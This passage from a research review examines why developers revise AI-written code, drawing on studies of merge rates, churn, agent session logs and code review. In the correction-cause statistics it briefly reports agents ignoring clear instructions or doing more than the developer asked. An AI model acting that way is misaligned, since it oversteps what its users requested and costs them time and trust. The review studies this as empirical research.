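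Four of those 15 PRs had passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting, type or checker problems. Only one had a fault in its main function. Formatting, type or checker problems were about as common among the eleven PRs that failed the hidden tests, at 73%. With so few PRs the evidence is weak, but it suggests that getting the function right and meeting the project's standards are largely separate skills.

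The larger study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches to their own projects from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

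The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR expressed each model's result as a share of that figure. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had once merged, although they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to a mergeable PR on average. Some of the difference between a working patch and an acceptable one is personal judgement, or a standard that has changed. The gap for AI patches also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so their larger gaps could reflect a strict project or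 a strict maintainer.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, either that the patch didn't solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that its quality was too low. The quality category covers both long-winded code and departures from the project's standards, so the exact share of rejections caused by standards can't be calculated. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections came from basic functional errors that the tests had missed. Standards therefore explain only some of the rejections.

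Quality problems differed between models and did not decrease steadily with each release. Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to quality alone, while the older model more often failed the tests. The next improvement in acceptance rate, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, came mostly from better quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

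Some of the conditions were unrealistic. Maintainers had no checkers or tests to run, so they may have objected to faults that a tool would normally have removed before review. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to feedback. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about quality and standards.

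The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and METR's *Notes*, which lists its shorter studies up to November 16, 2026, includes no follow-up. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, which is meant to test whether code is ready to merge, covers newer models. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reported in June that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the benchmark's "Diamond" measure and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Both companies have products to sell, stronger models have appeared since, and these scores don't separate breaches of standards from faulty code.

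### Are style problems cheap to fix?

Problems with formatting and with rules that tools check are mostly minor, because a reviewer can have the agent fix them in seconds. Haider and Zimmermann also found that comments on style were slightly more common in accepted PRs (10.6%) than in rejected ones (8.9%). They take this to mean that reviewers will spend time polishing code whose logic is already sound.

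Revisions take more effort when a person has to notice the problem. In its 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes, and at least 15, to make each of the four PRs that passed the tests mergeable. That average is about a third of the 1.3 hours the original maintainers had spent per task. The estimate is rough, and much of the time would go on tests and documentation. People also now hand much of this work to agents. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 26% of people's review comments on agent PRs were commands to an agent, compared with 2% on human PRs.

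Easy edits can multiply if the request is vague. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave Codex and Claude Code 60 small, already clean Java programs and asked them ten times in a row to keep refactoring, without saying what to improve. Most of the gain in quality came in the first round, but the agents kept editing and in the worst case rewrote the equivalent of 31 times the original code before they first stopped. This was a deliberately difficult test, but a team that tells an agent to "clean this up" whenever a file looks untidy could create many revisions that no standard required.

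None of these studies followed individual breaches of a project's standards to see whether someone later corrected them. The nearest evidence suggests that style doesn't cause extra revisions, since Xia and Miller found that commits for style or formatting changed agent-written lines only about half as often as human-written ones. This could be because few breaches get through review, or because developers leave them uncorrected. Mao and colleagues measured both the style of AI-written code and its later edits, but reported them separately.

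Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* that working code that departs from a project's conventions may become harder to maintain, and that nobody has studied this effect comprehensively. They have published a plan for a study but no results yet. Agents will solve issues that people had already closed before 2021, and checkers will compare the agents' solutions with the human ones and estimate how maintenance problems build up over successive releases. The agents' solutions will never enter a live project, so the study won't show whether developers would have revised them.

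## Does trial-and-error prompting cause revisions?

Missing context and house style matter when a developer knows what the code should do but the model lacks that information. Przymus and colleagues' last explanation covers developers who are still deciding what they want. They ask for a version to see whether an idea works, then revise the code as the idea changes. There is little evidence that this experimenting makes merged code change more. Logs of real sessions contain a lot of repeated prompting, but much of it happens before the first commit, so churn figures don't include it. The developer also usually seems to be pushing the model towards a fixed goal rather than experimenting.

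### Asking, looking and asking again

Suppose the cinema in Berlin wants customers to choose their own seats. A developer asks an agent to add a seat picker to the booking page and gives no other instructions. The agent draws the hall as a grid of small squares. She opens the page on her phone, finds the squares too small to tap, and asks for a list of rows instead. The list works, but she notices that couples can't tell which seats are side by side, so she asks the agent to show that too. The first version did what she had asked, but she hadn't thought about phones or couples until she saw a page.

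Programmers worked this way before coding agents existed. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how many GitHub projects have adopted coding agents, cites a 2023 paper by Barke, James and Polikarpova, who observed programmers using an early version of Copilot. Programmers with a clear goal preferred small suggestions that they could check quickly, which the paper called acceleration. Programmers without a plan, for instance because they were using an unfamiliar API, preferred larger suggestions as starting points, which it called exploration. Copilot could then only complete code at the cursor, whereas an agent can now build a whole working page for the developer to react to.

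Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, measured how often developers ask for something new and how often they ask for changes. They collected 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using chat logs saved in public repositories, and had a model label each one by purpose. Of these messages, 5.9% asked for something that didn't exist yet. Another 24.8% asked the assistant to adjust or refine code, and 7.2% redirected it when its code ran but didn't do what the developer wanted. Some of these follow-ups were only a few words long, such as "Nope, still gray."

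Those shares overstate experimentation because a request to adjust year-old project code gets the same label as a fifth attempt at a new page. Tang and colleagues found that developers repeated requests either because the assistant had missed their intention or because the goal or the surrounding system had changed, as when a developer asked to convert a program back to a library called cmdliner. Only a changed goal clearly fits the idea of trial and error.

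Most sessions were also short. The median was three messages, and 6,715 of the 11,579 sessions had three or fewer. Tang and colleagues also identified a group of 896 longer sessions, about 8% of the total, that mixed building, debugging and checking and had a median of 27 messages. Developers often continued the same work in a new chat, so these counts understate the number of rounds per task.

The speed of coding agents encourages people to work like this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent's median turn lasted about 20 seconds. Thinking through how a seat picker should behave on a phone might take an hour, so it is tempting to ask the agent for one and look at the result.

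Incomplete requests also encourage trial-and-error prompting. A third of the messages in *Programming by Chat* were 50 characters or shorter, and Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of the turns that Baumann and colleagues examined. The agent guesses the missing details, and developers often discover what they left out by seeing a guess they dislike.

A person who learns what they want by looking at a version would also revise a colleague's code. If a colleague had spent two days drawing the grid of seats, the developer would still have found the squares too small. She might have asked for a sketch first to avoid wasting two days, or kept the grid because replacing it would take another two. So experimenting can raise the revision rate of AI-written code above that of human code only if getting versions quickly leads people to try more of them or commit them earlier,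 and the attempts end up in the project's history.

### Which experiments does a churn figure count?

People use "trial and error" for three situations that leave different traces. A developer can go through several rounds of prompting in one session and commit only the last version, commit a draft and rework it later, or build a prototype (a version made to test an idea) and throw it away.

| What happens | Where the code goes | What a churn figure counts |
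|---|---|---|
| Several rounds inside one session | The agent overwrites the early versions, or the developer discards them, before any commit | Nothing |
| Someone commits a draft and reworks it | Into the main code | Every reworked line, if the change falls within the time window |
| Someone builds a prototype and throws it away | Usually a separate copy of the project, an unmerged PR or a prototyping website | Nothing, unless someone merges the prototype first |

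Suppose the seat picker's grid took 80 lines and the list that replaced it took 60. The developer commits only the list, and after the box-office staff have tried it for a few days, she changes 15 of its lines. She also has the agent build a 300-line 3D view of the hall in a separate copy of the project, but the manager sees and rejects it. Two-week churn is 15 of the 60 committed lines, or 25%.

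If she had merged the 3D view so that the manager could try it on the real website, then removed it a week later, churn would have been 315 out of 360 lines, or 88%. The experiments, their result and the code the agent wrote would have been the same.

A committed draft can look like a failed attempt when the developer is just working in stages. Al Mujahid and colleagues show a comment in which a developer credits Copilot with suggesting a marker for the end of a file. The commit that added it is titled "New architecture refactoring", and the commit that later changed the same block is titled "Finish refactoring new architecture". The developer was halfway through a reorganisation and would probably have changed the block whoever had suggested the marker.

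Prototypes are the hardest to find. Robbes and colleagues point out that tools for fast prototyping, such as Lovable and v0, start projects in the vendor's cloud, so public repositories contain few of their results. They add that an unmerged PR may have been a useful proof of concept. If some were, the lower merge rate of agent PRs overstates how often agents fail.

### How much code disappears before the first commit?

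Baumann and colleagues' dataset comes from developers who chose to publish their logs from Entire, a tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits. The researchers replayed every agent edit and compared the result with what the developer committed. Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. Developers discarded about 30%, and the agents overwrote about 8% themselves, typically after the user told them to redo something.

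By comparison, Rahman and colleagues found that developers changed 28% of agent-written lines in the months after the merge. The two groups of projects differ, but from these figures, developers seem to revise at least as much before the first commit as after the merge.

The 59.4% is probably too high. If a developer abandons an agent's work entirely, nobody commits the log and the session never enters the dataset. Baumann and colleagues could match lines to commits unambiguously in only 47.7% of sessions. The figure was 44.3% in their April 2026 release, before the number of repositories more than tripled and the share of Claude Code sessions fell.

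*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) linked chat sessions to project histories and found that a later commit followed nearly all of them. This is weak evidence that few sessions are throwaway experiments, because the sessions came from chat logs saved in repositories, so someone must have committed at least the log. The study also excluded projects that looked like toys or homework, where people might well experiment most.

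### Are developers changing their minds?

Developers may discard code because it was an experiment or because it doesn't work. Baumann and colleagues had models label what users did in each session. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work on about half of their prompts.

Their labels for this pushback don't distinguish missing context from exploration. "Correction" includes supplying a missing fact, such as which kind of request an API accepts, which fits missing context. It also includes changing direction, such as deciding on second thought to skip the tests, which fits exploration.

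A more useful label is "mind changers", which Baumann and colleagues use for people who change their goal. One first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it. "Expert nitpickers", the most common type of user, keep a stable goal and correct how the agent carries it out. Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of these sessions and 8.0% of others. If handing everything to an agent went together with aimless experimenting, the share of mind changers should be higher in vibe coding sessions.

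These numbers are rough. The model's label matched the researchers' in 69 of 100 test sessions. Each session gets one label for its main pattern, so a single change of mind in a long session may not affect the label. A developer who asks for a different design the next day, in a new session, wouldn't count as a mind changer either.

The subject of the work is weaker evidence. Users pushed back most often, on 74% of prompts, when working on the visible part of an application, where people judge a result by looking at it. That fits users exploring by trial and error, but the rate was just as high for a group of prompts about debugging version-control records, where there is little to look at.

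Some developers change course before any code exists, because Claude Code can write a plan and wait for approval. That step makes up 0.1% of the agent's actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Developers can learn from a plan what they don't want before there is any code to revise.

### Why do developers correct agents?

A second study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined the reasons for corrections in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. It combined a newer collection of the chat logs used in *Programming by Chat* with Baumann and colleagues' April release, so the three studies share much of their data and don't confirm one another independently. The median session had one user message in Codex, three in Cursor and Copilot, five in Claude Code and eight in OpenCode, another coding agent.

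A model searched each session for episodes in which the developer visibly corrected or objected to the agent's work. A second pass removed nearly half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts read 200 of these and agreed that 93% were genuine. The model then labelled the causes of each episode, which could have more than one.

| Cause of the correction | All episodes | Chat in a code editor | Command-line agents |
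|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | 30.0% | 48.5% |
| The log doesn't show the cause | 26.9% | 29.0% | 22.9% |
| The instruction was vague or incomplete | 15.4% | 17.7% | 11.2% |
| The agent acted before gathering enough information | 11.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.5% | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| The agent lost track of something said earlier | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
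| The agent's default habit overrode a stated preference | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

Vague or incomplete instructions are the closest match for trial and error. In one case, a developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination and got a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. There were about 2,500 such episodes, or one for every eight sessions on average. Not all of them count as exploration, because some developers knew exactly what they wanted and forgot to say it.

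In the largest group, the agent ignored a clear instruction. None of the three explanations that Przymus and colleagues proposed fits this group, because the developer had said what they wanted and the agent had the information it needed.

This method records only agent mistakes, so it misses cases where an agent does exactly what a developer asked and the developer then prefers something else. The cause labels were also the least reliable part of the analysis. Two researchers chose the same label for 65% of episodes, and the model matched their agreed label for 72%. A more reliable finding is that corrections per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, so a growing share of what developers still ask agents to redo may come from developers changing their minds.

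In a real session, a message like "make the squares bigger" could be a new requirement or a correction. Researchers can separate the two when they script the session themselves. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) ran 12 models on 61 tasks under three development scenarios, and counted messages that add a requirement separately from messages that correct the agent.

### A codebase with no human author

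A project's commits can also show traces of exploration. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) published the full development record of Extractor, a 21,000-line Python tool. Claude wrote all of its code and tests over several weeks from 678 user instructions. Extractor examines compiled Apple programs to work out the format of the messages they exchange, which Apple mostly doesn't publish.

Leith divided the code into 1,848 blocks, short runs of statements with no branching, and traced each one through the project's 210 commits. Most blocks never changed. About 400 changed once or twice, and very few changed more often. Three of the tool's modules, writeto.py, foreign.py and repeated.py, accounted for 79.2% of the churn. They do the main work of deciphering Apple's programs, and Leith links their churn to the exploratory nature of that work.

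This is the best evidence that exploration drives revisions in committed code, but it doesn't show that prompting is the cause. Claude had to find out how Apple's software behaves, and a human programmer with the same job would also have written a version, tested it against the compiled programs and rewritten it. If these three modules hold a large part of the code, some of the concentration would be expected anyway. Extractor is also one unusual project with no human-written version for comparison, so its percentages may not apply to a shop's website or a bank's payment system.

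Leith also searched the session transcripts for revisions that the commits don't show. In 15 of the 105 cases (14.3%) in which Claude wrote code and ran tests on it, the tests caught an error that Claude fixed before committing. Eight of those errors were in the tests and four were in the tool's code. In the other three cases, Claude had changed the code correctly but had not updated older tests to match. These fixes are ordinary debugging rather than experiments, but they are also missing from the commit history.

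When agents test their own work, developers may also use fewer of their messages to report failures. In Extractor's sessions, 1.8% of the user's instructions reported a failure, compared with 24.0% of messages in *Programming by Chat*. Requests to adjust code were still six times as common as requests for something new.

### Does the timing fit?

A developer who merges a trial version usually learns within days whether it works, so whole functions that are removed within a week or two of merging would fit the trial-and-error explanation well.

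The studies of merged code mostly show a different pattern. Rahman and colleagues found almost no gap in the first two weeks, while Mao and colleagues found extra edits mainly at 30 and 90 days. Even Devin's quick follow-up changes looked more like planned stages than abandoned ideas.

The late edits fell on a few commits that developers changed repeatedly, which looks more like code that people kept and had to maintain than a forgotten trial. The excess of late edits doesn't completely rule out exploration, though, because a team can merge a trial feature, forget about it and remove it three months later.

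Baumann and colleagues know from session logs which sessions involved a change of goal and which commits those sessions produced, but their survival figure only covers code up to the commit. Tracking the same lines for three months after the merge would show whether code from experimental sessions changes sooner than code from sessions with a stable goal.

### Is short-lived code a waste?

Robbes and colleagues argue that high churn may sometimes be a good sign. When code takes days to write, a team usually builds one design, but if an agent can write it in minutes, the team can build several, compare them and keep the best. Robbes and colleagues describe the rest as exploratory code that "may have a very short, but very useful, life". They offer this as a possibility for others to study, and didn't measure how often it happens. They also note that researchers have traditionally associated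 high churn with defects.

The argument works best when the discarded code informs a decision. Baumann and colleagues put the median cost of vibe coding at $2.71 per 100 committed lines, so the cinema's 300-line 3D view would cost about $8. If seeing the view stops the manager from ordering a feature nobody would use, the money was well spent, even though all the code is thrown away.

The larger loss is people's time. Vibe coding took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, about twice as long as sessions in which the developer wrote some of the code (5.5 minutes). Tang and colleagues estimate that 90.5% of the episodes in which developers corrected an agent took only effort and trust from them and did not damage the project. More time is lost as more people get involved. If the developer discards the 3D view before anyone else sees it, she loses a few minutes. If a colleague has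 reviewed it, the colleague loses time too, and once it is in the main code, other people may have started building on it.

Keeping a prototype can be worse than throwing it away. Baumann and colleagues ran a security checker on the code before and after each commit and found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 problems per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written entirely by people. The gap may overstate the danger, because one rule about automated GitHub workflows produced a third of all the warnings. The researchers also didn't record which code had started as an experiment. Still, a prototype that goes into production unchanged would have zero churn, and its security problems would remain.

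## What else could cause more revisions?

Developers might revise AI-written code more often even if models knew every project and followed every rule. AI-written changes can be longer than human ones, affect files that are edited more often, serve different purposes and be reviewed differently. Models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the project. Any of these could create or hide a difference in how often AI-written and human-written code is revised. Researchers have only partly separated the effects of these factors from the three explanations Przymus and colleagues proposed.

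### Longer changes and newer code

At Google, AI-written changes to C++ code were much longer than human-written ones and contained more new code. Tran and colleagues give these medians:

| Median | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 89 | 33 |
| Files touched | 3 | 2 |
| Share of the change that is new code | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Lines per function | 11 | 15 |
| Complexity score per function | 3 | 3 |

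AI-written functions were shorter than human ones and no more complex, so the changes are probably longer because they contain more functions.

Length could account for much of the extra review. If every line were equally likely to draw a comment, an 89-line change would draw 2.7 times as many comments as a 33-line one. The actual ratios at Google were lower, at 1.39 for comments and 1.92 for blocking threads, so on that assumption AI-written code drew fewer of both per line. But reviewers may skim long changes. If comments grew only with the square root of length, so that a change four times as long drew twice as many, the expected ratio would be 1.64. Length would then explain the extra comments but not all of the extra blocking threads. These estimates are rough, because a ratio of medians can differ a lot from a ratio of averages.

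New code may also need more revision, whoever writes it, because its decisions about names, inputs and errors are all untested. An edit to an old function changes a few lines, and years of use have already tested the rest.

Researchers could isolate both effects by comparing AI-written and human-written changes of similar length and with a similar share of new code. Google has enough of each to do this. The middle half of AI-written changes ran from 27 to 230 lines, and the middle half of human-written ones from 8 to 122. Tran and colleagues say their comparisons account for length and new code, but their published review ratios are unadjusted.

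In open-source projects, the difference in length should lead to fewer revisions of agent code. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* that agent PRs were smaller and more localised than human ones. Yet Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent PRs had higher odds of a follow-up fix. Smaller PRs have fewer lines that can fail, so adjusting for size would probably widen that gap.

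### The project and the file

Some files change more often than others. At the cinema, developers edit the booking page every week but haven't opened the code that formats postal addresses in years. They will probably revise new lines on the booking page sooner than new lines in the address code, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Rahman and colleagues tested how well they could predict, at the time of the merge, which files with agent-written code developers would later modify. Predictions from the code's tokens (its words and symbols) had an AUC of 0.70, while predictions from only the file's size and recent changes had an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen file that later changed above one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tokens that the first prediction relied on most did not point to the lines that developers later modified.

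Predicting when a change would come was much harder. Rahman and colleagues used features such as a file's age and recent changes to sort modifications into four periods, from within a day to more than a month. The predictions scored 0.31, where guessing would score 0.25 and perfect prediction 1.

The result suggests that where agent-written code goes matters more than how it looks. It is weaker evidence that code quality doesn't matter, because large files get more edits to other people's lines, and the code's tokens don't show whether the agent lacked context.

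Projects differ as well as files, and they seem to differ more for agents than for people. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how long PRs waited until someone merged or closed them. He used a multilevel model, which splits the variation in waiting times into differences between projects and differences between PRs in the same project:

log(1 + hours) = average + known characteristics + project offset + remainder

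A project's offset is how much slower or faster it is than average, after adjusting for characteristics such as the PR's size, the agent and the project's popularity. If the offsets have variance τ² and the remainder has variance σ², the share of variation that lies between projects is τ² / (τ² + σ²). For agent PRs in 392 repositories, this share was 0.39.

Russo then compared 10,623 agent PRs with 36,102 human PRs in 280 repositories. The variance between projects was 1.76 times as large for the agent PRs (interval 1.41 to 2.18). If a typical PR waits ten hours, then in a project one standard deviation slower than average, an agent PR would wait about 28 hours and a human PR about 22 hours.

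Requests for changes followed the same pattern, so how often reviewers send a PR back depends more on the project when an agent wrote it than when a person did. Rejections did too, but Russo found no detectable difference for review rounds or comments. The reason for the pattern isn't clear. The role of the developer who started the agent accounted for little of the difference, though Russo could measure it only indirectly, and too few projects had published rules on agents to test the effect of those rules. Projects also varied more in the size of agent PRs than in the size of human ones, so part of the difference may come from what developers ask agents to do before review begins.

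Russo's figures show how much projects differ, but they don't show that agents' code needs more changes on average. They also leave out changes made after the PR closes. Still, because projects differ, a figure pooled across them may reflect the choice of projects as much as the quality of the code.

Comparing code within a repository controls for differences between projects but not between files. A stricter comparison would follow AI-written and human-written lines added to the same file in the same month. Rahman and colleagues approximated this by adjusting for each file's age and recent activity. Their hazard ratio barely changed, so busy files explain little of the difference between AI-written and human-written code in their data.

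### Different work, different users

Developers may give AI different tasks from the ones they do themselves. Suppose they revise 5% of changes to build scripts and 30% of new features, whoever wrote them. If features make up 70% of the AI-written changes and 30% of the human-written ones, and build scripts make up the rest, developers will revise 22.5% of the AI-written changes and 12.5% of the human-written ones, a gap due entirely to the mix of tasks.

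The mix of tasks can favour either agent or human code. *An Empirical Study of Failed Agentic Pull Requests in GitHub* (2026) examined 33,000 PRs from five agents. Projects merged PRs for documentation, build updates and continuous integration (the automated system that builds and tests each change) at the highest rates, and those for bug fixes and performance at the lowest. Routine work therefore makes up a larger share of the agent code that gets merged than of the code agents propose. If routine work needs fewer revisions later, this would make agents' merged code look more durable.

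A company that pushes AI use strongly may see the opposite. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of PRs they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Merged PRs barely changed when the order came, rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The added PRs were larger and were more often features or bug fixes than routine changes.

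A target like this could also create revisions by itself. An engineer who has to merge twice as many PRs can split one job into two. If the second PR edits lines from the first, a line-tracking study would count that as a revision. He and colleagues found that neither splitting work nor working longer could account for most of the increase.

Comparing PRs for the same type of task removes some of the difference in the mix of tasks, and it hardly changed Rahman and colleagues' hazard ratio. But tasks of the same type can still differ in difficulty. A "bug fix" can be a correction to a misspelled button label or to a fault that appears once a month under heavy traffic, and developers can give AI the easier ones. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that AI's share of a change may depend on the task's difficulty, the author's experience and the team's review habits.

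The people who use agents may also work differently. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes research by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou at Rochester Institute of Technology, who sorted 25,264 agent PRs by who reviewed them and who added commits. Usually one developer did both, and nobody else on the project saw the code. A developer working alone has little reason to finish everything before merging, because they can correct it the next morning without taking up a colleague's time. Their code would change more often after the merge even without AI.

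He et al. compared developers with themselves before they adopted AI, which controls for lasting differences between people. However, they measured how many PRs developers merged, not how often anyone revised the code. To isolate the effects of tasks and users on revision, researchers would need to list tasks, randomly assign which ones each developer does with AI, and follow the code for several months. None of the studies of merged code did this.

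### Too much review, or too little

Code review can change how often code is revised. Strict reviewers ask for more changes before the merge, even if the code is no worse. Careless or overloaded reviewers miss faults, so those revisions happen after the merge.

Many agent PRs get little review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an estimate that 61.4% of them have no recorded human review. In Russo's data, projects merged 57.7% of accepted agent PRs within six minutes of opening. Agent PRs were also about three times as likely as human ones to be merged within two minutes without a review or comment.

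If light review caused later repairs, PRs that needed a fix should have had less review than those that didn't. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged agent PRs that later needed a verified fix with those that didn't. Across all repositories, the PRs that needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and had fewer review items, such as comments. But within repositories, a PR with ten times as many review items as another had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, while time under review had no clear effect.

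Both results can be true. Suppose one project discusses every PR at length and rarely needs fixes, while another barely reviews its PRs and often needs fixes. Across the two projects, the PRs that needed fixes will have had less review on average. Within each project, the difficult PRs may still attract both the most comments and the most fixes.

The number of commits in a PR was the best predictor of a verified fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues held the repository and the number of files constant and found that a PR with ten times the commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. A tenfold difference is extreme, since the median merged agent PR outside Codex had three commits, but even doubling the commits would multiply the odds by about 1.7. Most likely, hard jobs take more attempts before the merge and more repairs after it. A job could be hard because the model lacked context, the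 developer kept changing the request, or the problem itself was difficult, and a count of commits can't separate these causes.

Evidence from companies shows that AI also changes reviewers' workload. At the company that ordered its engineers to double their pull requests, each reviewer's load doubled, and within months automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. He et al. show that conditions there could lead to careless review, but not that more faults got through.

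*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers many more companies. Its August 2026 version uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't. Suppose reviewers at one firm asked for changes to 10% of PRs before it adopted agents and 19% afterwards, while the share at other firms rose from 10% to 11%. The estimated effect of adoption would be eight percentage points, the nine-point rise minus the one point that would probably have come anyway.

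Chen and Stratton found that the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled after firms adopted agents, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). That could be a rise from about 5% to 10% or from about 20% to 40%, which would put very different burdens on a team.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, an essay in his software newsletter. The table compares the two versions. Its August figures for comments and review time come from the report that Slashdot reproduced.

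| Change after firms adopted coding agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| PRs | +23% | +35.7% |
| Comments per PR | +35% | +38.6% |
| Review time | +49% (until merge) | +56.1% (until approval) |

This is the best evidence that adopting agents increases revision before the merge, because the design controls for lasting differences between firms and for trends they all share. It depends on the assumption that, without agents, adopters would have followed the same trend as the other firms. It also covers every PR at a firm, including those that people wrote without AI, so it doesn't compare AI-written code directly with human-written code.

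In both versions, lines of code grew about 6% more than PRs did (1.30 / 1.23 and 1.44 / 1.357), so longer PRs can't explain much of the near-doubling in revisions. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found that the average didn't change after adoption. This is evidence against a shift to harder work, at least in ways the predictions could detect.

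The rise in comments is less convincing, because AI wrote some of them. According to the report on Slashdot, about 80% of the firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, and AI wrote 23.3% of all review comments. Suppose a PR used to draw 100 comments, all from people, and now draws 135. If AI wrote 23.3% of those, people wrote about 104, hardly more than before. The 23.3% covers all the firms, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that automated reviewers could account for most of the rise.

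Reviewers may also examine code more strictly when they suspect that AI wrote it. Chen and Stratton's data can't easily distinguish this strictness from worse code, since both lead to more requests for changes. If strictness were the whole cause, human-written PRs should also draw more requests once reviewers no longer know who wrote what. Researchers could test this by hiding the author's identity and giving the same PRs to several reviewers.

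Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most overloaded teams approve code without reading it, and that the code they ship breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading the November version, which found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Reviewers at these firms seem to have taken longer instead of letting more faults through. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor measure of serious failures. Bug reports also leave out most of the later edits counted in line-tracking studies.

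### Ordinary mistakes

Some faults have causes other than these three. Suppose the cinema refunds tickets up to 24 hours before a show, and the developer tells the model this rule. The model's code checks whether more than 24 hours remain, so it refuses a refund to a customer who asks exactly 24 hours before the show. The model had the rule, the code follows the project's style, and the developer never changed her mind. Tufano and colleagues' catalogue contains many mistakes of this kind.

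People make the same mistakes, so these mistakes would widen the gap only if models made them more often. The evidence from Google is mixed. Its checkers reported slightly fewer correctness and safety problems per line in AI-written code than in human-written code (a ratio of 0.94). The ratio was higher for mistakes with numbers and conversions (1.25) and lower for code that uses memory it no longer owns (0.71). Sanitizers, which check a running program for errors such as invalid memory access, found problems about 1.3 times as often with AI-written changes as with human-written ones.

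The sanitizer figure counts problems per change, and the typical AI-written change was 2.7 times as long, so the figure doesn't show that AI made more mistakes per line. The checkers' ratio is per line, but review had already removed some of the mistakes. Build failures don't show the cause either, since a build can fail because of a missing bracket or a call to a function that the project doesn't have.

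To measure ordinary mistakes alone, researchers would have to give a model and a programmer the same description of a task, including every project fact and rule it depends on, and count the mistakes in their code before anyone reviews it. This is hard in a live project because some of what the programmer knows isn't written down.

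## Does giving the model context, rules or feedback reduce revisions?

If developers revise AI-written code because the model lacked context, rules or feedback, supplying them should reduce revisions. Researchers have tried supplying feedback on specific faults, background about the task, files of project rules, automatic checkers and written specifications. Naming a particular problem usually helped with that problem, and a checker that located each broken rule helped a great deal. General files of project rules made little difference to whether agents completed their tasks. Only one of these experiments tracked code after developers had committed it. In that experiment, developers whose model had extra context changed its code sooner than the others did, though the difference could be due to chance.

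### What a missing ingredient can prove

Suppose researchers give the cinema's model the show_day function before it writes the confirmation email, and the model still writes its own date function. Missing context might not be the cause of the duplicate, or the model might have overlooked show_day among the rest of its input. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence against an explanation unless the researchers also check that the model used what they gave it.

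Success in these experiments also doesn't translate directly into fewer revisions. Suppose 40 of every 100 AI-written changes break a house rule, reviewers catch 30 of them, and developers later fix 4 of the 10 that get through. A tool that halves the violations would save 15 revisions during review but only 2 after the merge. Most of these experiments count warnings, violations or failed tests in code that nobody merged, so their results are better evidence about revisions before the merge than about churn or survival afterwards.

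### Naming the fault

Tran and colleagues at Google tested feedback on 50 C++ functions that had each received at least one warning about inefficiency. They deleted the body of each function, kept its inputs, outputs and intended logic, and asked a coding agent to rewrite the function. The agent tried each function three times with each of three prompts, for a total of 450 attempts. The basic prompt asked only for the function, the second added general feedback, and the third added feedback that named the types of inefficiency to avoid.

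| Version of the function | Warnings per function | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
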